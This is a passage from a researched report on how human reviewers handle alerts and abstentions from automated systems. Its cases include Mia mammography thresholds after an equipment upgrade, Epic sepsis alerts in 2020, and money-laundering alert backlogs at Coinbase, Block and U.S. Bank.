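The first, fourth and fifth rows cover the 45,444 screenings that Kheiron had not used to set thresholds. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked, and Mia's scores evidently rose as a result. Human readers were hardly affected. The first reader flagged between 3.8% and 6.9% of women each month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it, and was slightly more accurate after it.

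With the separate thresholds, Mia flags a score of 0.35 on a machine with the old software but not on one with the new software. Compared with the maker's threshold, they cut Mia's flags from 21,929 to 5,896 and the number of cancers it flagged, out of 303, from 298 to 277. The service would have had about 760 fewer flags for each cancer that Mia no longer picked up. Only part of that gain came from allowing for the upgrade, and the rest came from correcting a threshold that had never suited these machines.

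The service's own readers had found the 303 cancers, which favours the humans in any comparison. With the separate thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that were found between screenings in women the service had sent home.

### The extra work from the flags

In Britain two people read each woman's images, and a third decides when they disagree. If Mia replaced one of the two, the number of disagreements sent to the third reader would be at least the number of women Mia flags minus the number its human partner flags. The human partner flags about 54 women per 1,000, so the third reader would have at least 30 to 80 extra decisions per 1,000 women with the old machine software and at least 180 to 330 with the new.

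Grampian had 11 readers and screened about 18,600 women a year. With every machine on the new software and a single local threshold, the third reader would have between 3,400 and 6,200 cases a year. Mia would save 18,600 first or second readings, so on paper the readers would still do fewer readings overall. But the third reader would spend most of the time dismissing false flags. One flag in 74 was a cancer at the maker's threshold and one in 21 at the separate thresholds, compared with one in nine for the first human reader. Experiments would be needed to show whether radiologists keep looking carefully at flags that are nearly always wrong.

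The clinics that do the follow-up tests were seeing about 50 women per 1,000, and the British standard for recalls is below 90. If every flag had led to a recall, the single local threshold would have sent them 238 to 386 per 1,000 on the new machine software, five to eight times their usual load. Even the separate thresholds would have sent 130, which exceeds the standard. Kheiron itself recommends using Mia together with a human reader.

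### Resetting a threshold after an equipment change

Noticing a jump like this takes little time. Each of the four main machines screened roughly 350 women a month, so 50 women is about three days' work for one machine. A program that normally flags 10% of women will flag around five of those 50. If it flags 15, something has probably changed.

Setting a new threshold properly takes much longer, because it requires confirmed cancer cases. Screening found cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women, or 12 to 13 cases a month across the Grampian service. At that rate, the service would need about 16 months to collect 200 confirmed cases, the number in Kheiron's calibration data. The study had so few cancers from after the upgrade that the team had to add 35 more from one machine.

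In the meantime, a clinic could raise the threshold until the program flags the same share of women as before the upgrade. This requires only the scores from a few weeks of screenings, but it assumes that the upgrade raised scores by a similar amount for healthy women and women with cancer. If healthy women's scores rose more, the new threshold would miss cancers that the old one caught, and nobody would know until enough cancers had accumulated. A second human reading of the images that score just below the new threshold would reduce this risk during the first months.

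Clinics often cannot make such a change themselves. In Grampian the maker provided the thresholds, and many screening centres would lack the data or expertise to reset them even if the software allowed it. A national body with images from many machines could reset the thresholds for all the centres, ideally before the machines' new software goes live. At the least, the people who schedule an upgrade to an X-ray machine should tell those who run the program that reads its images.

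The Thai clinics had more work for people because the photographs were worse, and better lighting, dilated pupils or a different fallback would have helped. In Grampian the images were still as readable to people as before, and the extra flags gave no information about the women. The number of cases sent to people looks much the same in both situations, so an operator needs another comparison to distinguish them. In Grampian the operator could compare the flags with the first reader's rate, which stayed steady. In Thailand a specialist could check a sample of rejected photographs to see how many were really unreadable.

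### Eight programs on the same eye photographs

Programs can also differ widely in how many cases they send to people, even without a software change. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 comparison in which eight commercial retinopathy programs graded the same 201,438 routine screenings from north-east London. The programs flagged between 23% and 74% of the screenings. Among people with no visible retinopathy, false alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most dangerous cases, so they differed mainly in how much work they would leave to human graders.

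England screens about 2.2 million people with diabetes a year. By the review's calculation, the best of the eight programs would take 1.7 million screenings off the graders' queue and the worst only 572,000. A hospital that chose its program for its ability to catch dangerous disease could have 740 human gradings per 1,000 patients, when another product would have left it 230. The review recommends evaluating a program in the population and workflow where it will run before introducing it, which fits the experience in Grampian and Thailand.

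In the English evaluations, people also checked some of the screenings that a program had cleared, in one case a random 10%. Such a sample can reveal missed disease that the queue of flagged cases would not show. Had the Scottish upgrade lowered Mia's scores instead of raising them, the program would have flagged fewer women and missed more cancers, and the readers would have had less work. A 10% sample would work reasonably well in eye screening, where about 122 people in 1,000 have disease that needs referral. If a program missed half of them, the sample would turn up about six missed cases per 1,000 patients screened. In breast screening, with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the same failure would produce one missed cancer in the sample for every 2,500 women screened, or about one every seven weeks in a service of Grampian's size. A sudden drop in the share of women flagged would show up within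 days, and a screening service should treat it as seriously as a rise.

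## Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals in spring 2020

Three weeks after their first Covid-19 cases, 24 US hospitals had 43% more sepsis alerts a day than in an ordinary week, despite having 35% fewer patients. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after its nurses reported that there were too many. Many of the extra alerts across the 24 hospitals may have been correct, because the patients had changed. In Grampian, by contrast, Mia's flags had multiplied because of new machine software, while the women who came for screening stayed much the same.

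### From a score to an alert

Epic's sepsis model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The 2020 version was a weighted formula of vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (Piatek), Karandeep Singh, who heads Michigan's committee on clinical AI, describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6.

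A threshold this low produces many false alarms by design. If the scores were accurate percentages, 94% of patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours. Hospitals accept this because a late diagnosis is dangerous. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) cites an estimate that mortality rises by about 8% with each hour of delay in treatment.

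*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examines two Houston emergency departments where an Epic sepsis score of 6 or more triggers a pop-up that interrupts doctors and nurses when they open the patient's record. The required response varies by hospital. Michigan's children's intensive care unit uses a different alert, based on rules about vital signs, which is described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024). The bedside nurse must answer seven questions about the child. If the nurse has not done so after 15 minutes, the software notifies the charge nurse every 15 minutes until the form is complete. A score of at least 4 out of 10 triggers a page calling a doctor or nurse practitioner to a meeting at the bedside.

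In three months, 895 of these alerts led to 503 completed forms and 40 positive results. A year later, 925 alerts led to 532 forms and 12 positive results, or about one positive result for every 77 alerts. Routine treatment triggered some alerts. In one case, a respiratory therapist had confirmed a recorded heart rate of 531 while the child was wearing a vibrating chest vest.

### More alerts from fewer patients

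Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the Epic model's scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first Covid-19 case and applied a threshold of 6 everywhere. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, so their figures are numbers of patients flagged, and staff may have seen more pop-ups.

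| Week, counted from the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the last column. Planned surgery patients are less likely to trigger the alert, so when they stay at home, the share of flagged patients rises without any new alerts. This happened in the first week after the first case, when the number of alerts hardly changed. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from sicker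 patients, a change in how well the model's scores fitted them, or both.

How much each nurse's alert load rose depends on staffing. With the same number of nurses as before, each would have had 43% more alerts. If hospitals had cut ward staff in line with patient numbers, a nurse with five patients would have gone from one flagged patient every two days to one every day.

Neither figure seems overwhelming. If each alert took 15 minutes, which is longer than a prompt response and bedside meeting took in the children's unit, the 410 extra alerts would add about 100 hours of work a day, or just over four hours per hospital. Some wards probably had a much heavier load than this average, since the share of flagged patients generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. According to Singh, Michigan's nurses said the number of alerts felt untenable.

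### Sicker patients or a misled model

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the Michigan pause to "spurious alerting". They call it a case of "dataset shift", their term for distribution shift, and write that the shift altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A model that had learned to treat fever as a sign of sepsis would have flagged many patients whose fever came from the coronavirus. Karandeep Singh, whose committee switched the model off, co-wrote the letter.

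He also co-wrote the 24-hospital study, which came out four months later and is more cautious. Wong and colleagues suggest that cancelled surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share of alerts, and they say they did not evaluate the model's accuracy. In the first wave, more than a quarter of hospitalised Covid-19 patients needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so a warning that one of them was deteriorating would often have been right. Wong and colleagues add that correct alerts can also disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit Covid-19.

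The number of alerts does not show which account is right. A hospital would have to check what share of flagged patients had sepsis before and during the surge. Ostermayer and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 12% of the model's alerts on admitted patients were correct. If that share had halved during the surge, 100 records from each period would have contained about 12 true cases before it and 6 during it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 400 records from each period, the numbers would be 48 and 24, which is fairly convincing. But few hospitals could have spared the doctors to review 800 records in April 2020, and Michigan had to decide what to do without knowing whether the alerts were wrong.

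### Evidence on alert fatigue

The 24-hospital study did not measure whether nurses responded less carefully as alerts increased. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in clinics around New York responded to 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening tests, and 326,000 drug alerts received between 2010 and mid-2013. They tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, when people get too much information to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, when people stop noticing a particular alert after seeing it for long enough.

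The data fitted overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each additional five percentage points of repeats (the same reminder about the same patient in the same year). Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was about flu vaccination, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

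A 30% reduction per reminder is large enough that adding reminders can lower the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the median of 3.2, and accepts 20% of them, or 60 per 100 visits. With four per visit, the clinician would accept 14%, or 56 per 100 visits, and with five, about 10%, or 49. This assumes that the reminders caused the lower acceptance, which an observational comparison of clinicians cannot prove. Clinicians who got more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Those who got more drug alerts were also more likely to accept reminders, which Ancker and colleagues suspect reflects unmeasured patient characteristics.

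Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits per year. But an annual total partly reflects how many days someone works, and it is a poor measure of the workload of a nurse on a ward that fills up within a week. The ten doctors and nurses whom Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed about the Epic alert in Chicago said they sometimes put other tasks first when there were many patients. Other results from Ancker and colleagues conflict with those of other studies. They cite one in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation, and a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each extra message per week reduced the odds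 of recalling a message's content by 41%. That trial is better evidence of cause and effect, although remembering a message is not the same as acting on an alert.

Newer work mostly reports harm from frequent alerts, but much of it relies on what staff say. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital with a different sepsis alert, and 50 of the 80 who knew the alert complained of fatigue. Of the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 59 supported switching the alert off temporarily. Only 92 of the 673 trainees replied, and annoyed users may have been more likely to reply. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of monitoring on hospital wards, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. In some of them, staff ignored or disabled alarms.

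Override rates are often the only figures available, and they are hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues give a published range of 49–96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors overrode 92.2% of the 7,098 drug-drug interaction alerts for inpatients at a Saudi hospital in 2020. But the two most common reasons doctors gave, 60% of the total, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose *as recommended*. Many of these alerts may therefore have had their intended effect, even though they were counted as overridden.

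Doctors may also override alerts selectively. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of 102,887 medication alerts in an emergency department, reports an override rate of 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. If exhausted doctors were dismissing every alert, the rates would not differ in this way. Neither study shows how often an override harmed a patient, which hospitals need to know.

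Staff can keep responding to alerts for months when there are few of them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed about 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and this share did not change over five months. COMPOSER differs from Epic's model in other ways, so low alert volume may not fully explain why nurses kept responding.

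### Silencing repeat alerts

The usual remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Ancker and colleagues found that a clinician who had overridden a reminder once had an 87.9% chance of overriding it again for the same patient. Silencing 100 such repeats would spare the clinician about 88 pointless interruptions and lose about 12 useful ones.

Silencing repeat alerts would not have prevented the increase in spring 2020, because the count of 1,363 a day already included at most one alert per patient per day. The increase came from more patients reaching the alert threshold. Limiting repeats would still have reduced pop-ups at a hospital that had no limit, but the number of patients to examine would have been the same.

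Two evaluations of the Epic model's second version, released in 2022, tested silencing. In one of them, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a team again led by Andrew Wong studied 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each tuned the model to their own patients. Without silencing, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. When the team simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the total number of alerts fell substantially, but the share that were correct stayed low because silencing removes correct alerts along with false ones. If 4 of 100 alerts are correct and silencing removes half of the correct alerts and half of the false ones, 2 of the remaining 50 are correct, and a nurse who has learned to expect false alarms has no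 reason to change that expectation.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got a more discouraging result from 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They used the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold or on how rare the disease is, so it can be high even if most alerts are false.

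The result depended heavily on what counted as a case. Tuttle and colleagues first followed the common practice of using one score per hospitalisation. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one at a threshold of 25. But this method requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin, and it ignores false alerts from earlier in sepsis patients' stays. So they also checked recent scores every hour against what happened in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they added an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance.

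They think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence later alerts that would be more useful. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 9 am and develops sepsis at 8 pm. Without silencing, the model could warn again at noon, eight hours ahead. With silencing, the next alert can't come until 5 pm, three hours ahead. The harm depends on what the nurse did after the first alert. If the nurse dismissed it as false, the patient loses five hours of warning, but if it led to closer observation, the loss may be small.

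The figure of 0.53 may understate the model's performance, because the calculation may treat a silenced patient as one without an alert. A correct warning at 9 am would then count as a missed case at 10 am, although the nurse already knows. The model was also not tuned to the Boston hospitals, and staff did not see its scores. In the four tuned systems, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours when they assessed each score separately, but they did not report how silencing changed it. Both studies support the view that silencing reduces interruptions without making alerts more reliable, and the Boston study also indicates that it can hide a patient who is getting worse.

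One way to limit this risk is to let a large rise in the score end the silence early, though neither study tested that. Another is to base the length of the silence on whether somebody has examined the patient. In Michigan's children's unit, a nurse who asks for more time silences the alert for 20 minutes, a negative result silences it for six hours, and a confirmed diagnosis silences it for 48 hours. Even so, more than half of the alerts there were repeats, partly because nurses had not completed the form.

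### Pausing the model

A pause removes the correct alerts along with the false ones. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found sepsis in 7% of 38,455 hospitalisations, and the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. These estimates, from before the second version, suggest that a pause might remove about 180 patients from the alert list per 1,000 hospitalisations, including about 23 with sepsis.

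The staff would have recognised some of those 23 anyway. Of the 2,253 Houston patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half got the alert only after the sepsis had begun. Michigan's pause may therefore have done little harm. But the estimates describe how the model performed in other patients, and the pandemic could have changed both its accuracy and the staff's ability to notice sepsis without it.

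Complaints from nurses led Michigan to pause the model between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients flagged had stayed at 9–10% for the eight weeks before the first case, and it reached 15% two weeks after it. If Michigan's figures were similar, a rule requiring a review at 15% would have given the committee about a week's notice. The committee could then have considered options short of a full pause, such as raising the threshold or having a small team of trained nurses check the alerts first and call the ward only when necessary.

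Hospitals that pause alerts also need a rule for restarting them. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee decided to "decommission" the model, but Michigan later used the original version's alerts again before switching to the second version in late 2024. A hospital that keeps calculating scores in the background during a pause can compare them with patients' eventual diagnoses and restart the alerts when accuracy has recovered. The four health systems in the 2026 validation similarly kept the original model running after the new version took over the alerts, without showing its scores to staff.

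## Backlogs of money-laundering alerts at Coinbase and Block

By the end of 2021, Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about transactions that might involve money laundering. It hired over 1,000 contractors to clear them. Auditors later checked the work of three contractors who had closed about 73,000 alerts, and more than half of it failed. Block, the payments company behind the money-transfer app Cash App, had a larger backlog of over 169,000 alerts in 2020. Financial firms have a legal duty to keep monitoring transactions and to report suspicious ones, so they can't pause their alerts as the University of Michigan could when nurses complained about its sepsis alerts.

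### From a transaction to a report

Monitoring software checks a firm's transactions against rules that describe patterns that can point to money laundering, and a match produces an alert. An analyst then examines the customer's history for an innocent explanation. If the analyst finds none, the firm sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates both companies. According to *Consent Order* (2025), its settlement with Block, the company's analysts had 60 days from an alert to record whether the firm should file a report.

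Analysts need time because a single transaction can look harmless on its own. One report about Cash App concerned 91 people who held 16,811 accounts and made 19,518 transactions totaling $1.6 million. The average transaction was about $82, so an analyst who looked at only one would probably have closed the alert.

*Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires these firms to file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. The duty covers transactions, or patterns of transactions, of at least $2,000 that the firm knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve crime, evade reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. If a scheme is ongoing, the firm must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

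The regulation does not specify whether a software alert counts as detection. Block's 60-day allowance fits a 30-day limit only if the 30 days begin when an analyst finds something suspicious. The limit would then never apply to an unread alert, and a firm with a long backlog could meet the deadline on every report it files while criminals keep using its accounts. Regulators can still act, because firms must also run an effective programme against money laundering, a wider duty that NYDFS found Block had breached.

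### How the backlogs grew

NYDFS examined Coinbase in 2020 and found serious weaknesses in its compliance work. According to Williams, in *New York Assesses Record AML Penalty Against Largest US Cryptocurrency Platform*, the company made progress in 2021 before "tremendous growth" in customers overwhelmed it. Coinbase had too few staff and, until November 2021, an inadequate case-management system for processing alerts. It also had a separate backlog of high-risk customers who needed closer background checks. According to the law firm Willkie (2023), this backlog included at least 14,000 customers at the end of 2021, and more than 10,000 of these cases were still open in July 2022.

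Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. NYDFS attributes this partly to Block's failure to predict how Cash App's growth would affect alerts and staffing, and partly to new monitoring tools that generated more alerts. The NYDFS order does not give the number of analysts. If each alert took half an hour to review, which is only a guess, about 20 more analysts over two years would have stopped the backlog from growing.

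The delays continued well after 2020. For reports that Block filed between February 2021 and September 2022, the average time from alert to report was 129 days, and some took over a year. Case investigations began an average of 70 days after the alert, longer than the 60 days that Block allowed for the initial review. These averages cover only alerts that ended in a report, so they don't show how long the others waited.

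Customer growth drove the volume of alerts at both companies. The software did not abstain from any decisions, and NYDFS did not find that it had misread unfamiliar data the way Mia did after the X-ray upgrade in Grampian. The two cases are therefore evidence about overload, not about how an abstaining model behaves under distribution shift. The companies also had more warning than Waymo or the hospitals, since they could watch their customer numbers rise month by month.

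| | Coinbase (January 2023) | Block (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reported backlog | over 100,000 alerts, late 2021 | over 169,000 alerts, 2020 |
| Penalty | $50 million | $40 million |
| Required spending on compliance | $50 million over two years | none specified |
| Independent monitor | 12 more months | 12 months, which NYDFS can extend |

Coinbase must also send NYDFS quarterly updates on its compliance spending. Block's monitor must assess whether the company's corrective measures are enough to prevent another backlog. NYDFS credits Block with already spending heavily to clear its backlogs and hiring more compliance staff. Block did not admit the findings, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Three months earlier, it had agreed to pay $80 million to 48 state regulators, according to *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*, a release from CSBS, the regulators'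 national association.

The fines are a poor guide to how seriously NYDFS takes a backlog of a given size. Robinhood's cryptocurrency unit paid $30 million in 2022 when fewer than 5,000 transactions were waiting for review. All three settlements also covered other failings, including weak identity checks at Coinbase and Block.

### More than 1,000 emergency reviewers

Coinbase hired the contractors in early 2022, working with NYDFS, and aimed to clear the backlog by the end of February. The company did not monitor who attended the training sessions and had no system for auditing the quality of the work, according to *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement with Coinbase for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Deficiencies* (2023), a summary of the order by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel.

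In March, Coinbase's own quality review found problems with some of the contractors. The company then hired an audit firm to check three of them, who had together closed about 73,000 alerts. The auditors reported in July that more than half had failed the quality check. According to the order, as summarized by the law firm BakerHostetler in Mondaq's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures*, one contractor failed on 96% of the alerts that the auditors sampled, and another failed on 73% of a sample of one kind of alert. Thousands of alerts needed a second review, according to Willkie. Coinbase did not tell NYDFS about the problems until July, although a memorandum it signed in February required it to report such problems as they arose.

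These failure rates may not be typical of all the contractors, because Coinbase sent the three contractors' work to auditors after its own review had raised doubts about some contractors. But 73,000 alerts is a large share of a backlog of little more than 100,000. It is also hard to say how much of the failure was due to the emergency, because there is no published failure rate for Coinbase's regular analysts, and Willkie reports that the company's closer checks on high-risk customers were cursory too.

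A reviewer can fail a check without having missed a crime. In a hypothetical batch where 5% of alerts deserve a report, a reviewer who closes every alert unread makes the right decision 95% of the time. A 96% failure rate is therefore possible only if nearly every sampled alert deserved a report or if the auditors also judged how the contractors investigated and documented each one. The second explanation is much more likely. A firm can't detect rubber-stamping by counting wrong decisions alone, because most decisions to close an alert are correct whether or not anyone read it.

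The contractors may have had enough time to do the work properly. A backlog of 100,000 alerts split among 1,000 people is 100 each. Someone who started in the middle of February would have had to review about ten a day to finish by the end of the month, or one every 48 minutes, plus a share of the new alerts that were still arriving. If the "three contractors" were staffing firms that supplied many of the reviewers, the failures were probably caused more by poor training and supervision than by haste. If they were three individuals, each of them closed over 24,000 alerts. Even over the six months to the end of June, that would have left about two and a half minutes per alert, which is too little time to check a customer's history.

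Training matters more when experienced reviewers are scarce. In Schwartz (2023), *Coinbase just reached a $100M settlement with New York regulators*, consultant Eric Soufer described how hard it was for cryptocurrency companies to find outside experts in this work. Charley Cooper of the blockchain firm R3 said traditional financial firms had an advantage because they typically have departments with decades of experience. An exchange that suddenly needs 1,000 reviewers will probably hire many people who have never done the job.

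The emergency hiring added much less reviewer capacity than the number of closed alerts suggested. If the overall failure rate applied to all 73,000 alerts, fewer than 36,500 of the reviews were sound. The contractor with the 96% failure rate completed one sound review for every 25 alerts. Nobody could tell which unsampled reviews were sound without rereading them, so the remedy requiring the least work was probably to redo all of that contractor's reviews and take larger samples from the rest.

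Coinbase could have found the problem in the first week by having an experienced analyst re-read 20 closed alerts from each group of contractors and flag any group with five or more failures. This check would have flagged a group with a true failure rate of 50% more than 99% of the time, and a group with a 5% failure rate about once in 400 samples. Instead, the quality review came in March, after the target date for clearing the whole backlog. An alert from December 2021 that a contractor had wrongly closed would have been at least six months old when the auditors reported, and Coinbase's records would have shown it as finished in the meantime.

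### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

A company with too many alerts could also raise its thresholds until the number fits its staff. There is no sign that Coinbase or Block did this or that NYDFS asked them to, and Block's new tools increased the number of alerts. NYDFS objected to one of Block's thresholds. For one of two data suppliers, Block's software raised an alert about a Bitcoin payment only if the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and it blocked the payment automatically only if the exposure exceeded 10%. Any transfer to such wallets is illegal, and Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero. The order does not connect this setting with staff shortages.

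U.S. Bank is an older case, and the clearest one, of a threshold set by staffing. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) says the bank, which had over $340 billion in assets in 2012, limited the number of alerts its monitoring software produced each month until 2014. The software had 22 rules, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. One employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked on depended increasingly on "staffing levels".

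Starting in 2007, the bank tested the caps by having investigators review a sample of alerts from just below the cut-off. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps for two more years.

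The bank also silenced repeat alerts, as hospitals do with sepsis warnings, but it did so for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 review of only three of the rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. When the bank later went back over its transactions, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because it suppressed alerts.

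Regulators object to such caps because a firm's duty to report depends on what it has reason to suspect, regardless of how many investigators it has. A cap also hides a shortage of investigators, because it keeps a backlog from forming. U.S. Bank could also have made better use of the 30 investigators it had. It capped each rule separately, so the software could drop a strong alert from one rule while investigators worked on a weak one from another.

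Lowering the thresholds without hiring more reviewers could have given the bank a backlog like Coinbase's, and in any given week it is better to review the most suspicious alerts properly than to review all of them badly. But the bank kept its caps for years despite evidence that the next alert below the cutoff was as likely as not to deserve a report. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, criticised it for choosing to cap alerts "rather than to increase capacity". FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

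To address staffing, the Department of Justice sought an order that would require the bank to meet FinCEN once a year for two years and explain why its resources were sufficient. The bank would also have to describe its independent tests of how the software generates alerts and how staff handle them. Testing alerts below the threshold takes little time for the information it gives. At half an hour each, reviewing 100 of these alerts a month would take about 50 hours, or roughly 1% of the time of 30 investigators.

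## Experiments on how reviewers handle the cases sent to them

Designers of abstaining systems usually test them without people, by combining old records of human decisions with the machine's decisions and computing how the pair would have done. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that this method assumes people who are told the machine abstained decide as they would with no machine. They and one earlier team tested this assumption on cases where a system had abstained, and it failed in both experiments. Most other research on reviewers covers ordinary AI advice or involves no AI, so it applies to abstention only by analogy.

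### Whether to show the system's guess

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a conservation project with motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten pictures show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of AI models scores each picture from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system abstains when the score falls between two limits. The researchers chose limits that pass about 1% of the pictures to people, which would cut the human work from 109,000 pictures a month (302 hours) to about 1,000 (about 3 hours).

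The pictures left for human reviewers are hard. Volunteers are right about 96% of the time on the project's pictures in general, but the 198 people whom Bondi and colleagues recruited online were right on only about 59% of the pictures on which the system abstained, where guessing gives 50%. Each participant judged 80 of these pictures, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers picked the pictures so that the system's own guess was right for exactly half, and did not tell participants that the system had abstained on all 80.

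| Share of pictures that people judged correctly | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of the abstention | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice that the system abstained | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or about 35 more correct answers a month on 1,000 pictures, and it costs nothing to display. The researchers suspect that people took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but did not time the answers. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice. Bondi and colleagues still doubt that the pattern will hold for other data and other kinds of reviewer.

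The guess did harm because people relied on it at the wrong times. Without the notice, seeing the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the system got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it got wrong. People and the system tended to fail on the same pictures, so when the system was right, most people already agreed with it and had little to gain. People were also more than twice as likely to move towards the guess when they were unsure of their own answer.

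Given these two figures, showing the guess improves reviewers' accuracy only if the guess is right on more than about 63% of the abstained cases. In Bondi's full set of abstained pictures it was right on 57.7%, so showing it would lower accuracy by a little under one point. In the invented system with 10,000 cases a day, the guess is right on 65% of the cases handed over at a threshold of 0.70, and showing it would make almost no difference. At the strict threshold of 0.95, it is right on about 85% of the 3,000 cases handed over, and showing it would raise accuracy by about three points.

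Even then, reviewers would get about 130 more of the easy cases right but miss about 40 more of the system's errors, which the review is meant to catch. The calculation also assumes that people rely equally on good and bad guesses. Under distribution shift, the system's guesses usually get worse but are presented the same way, so hiding them is the safer default.

### When the system abstains on part of a case

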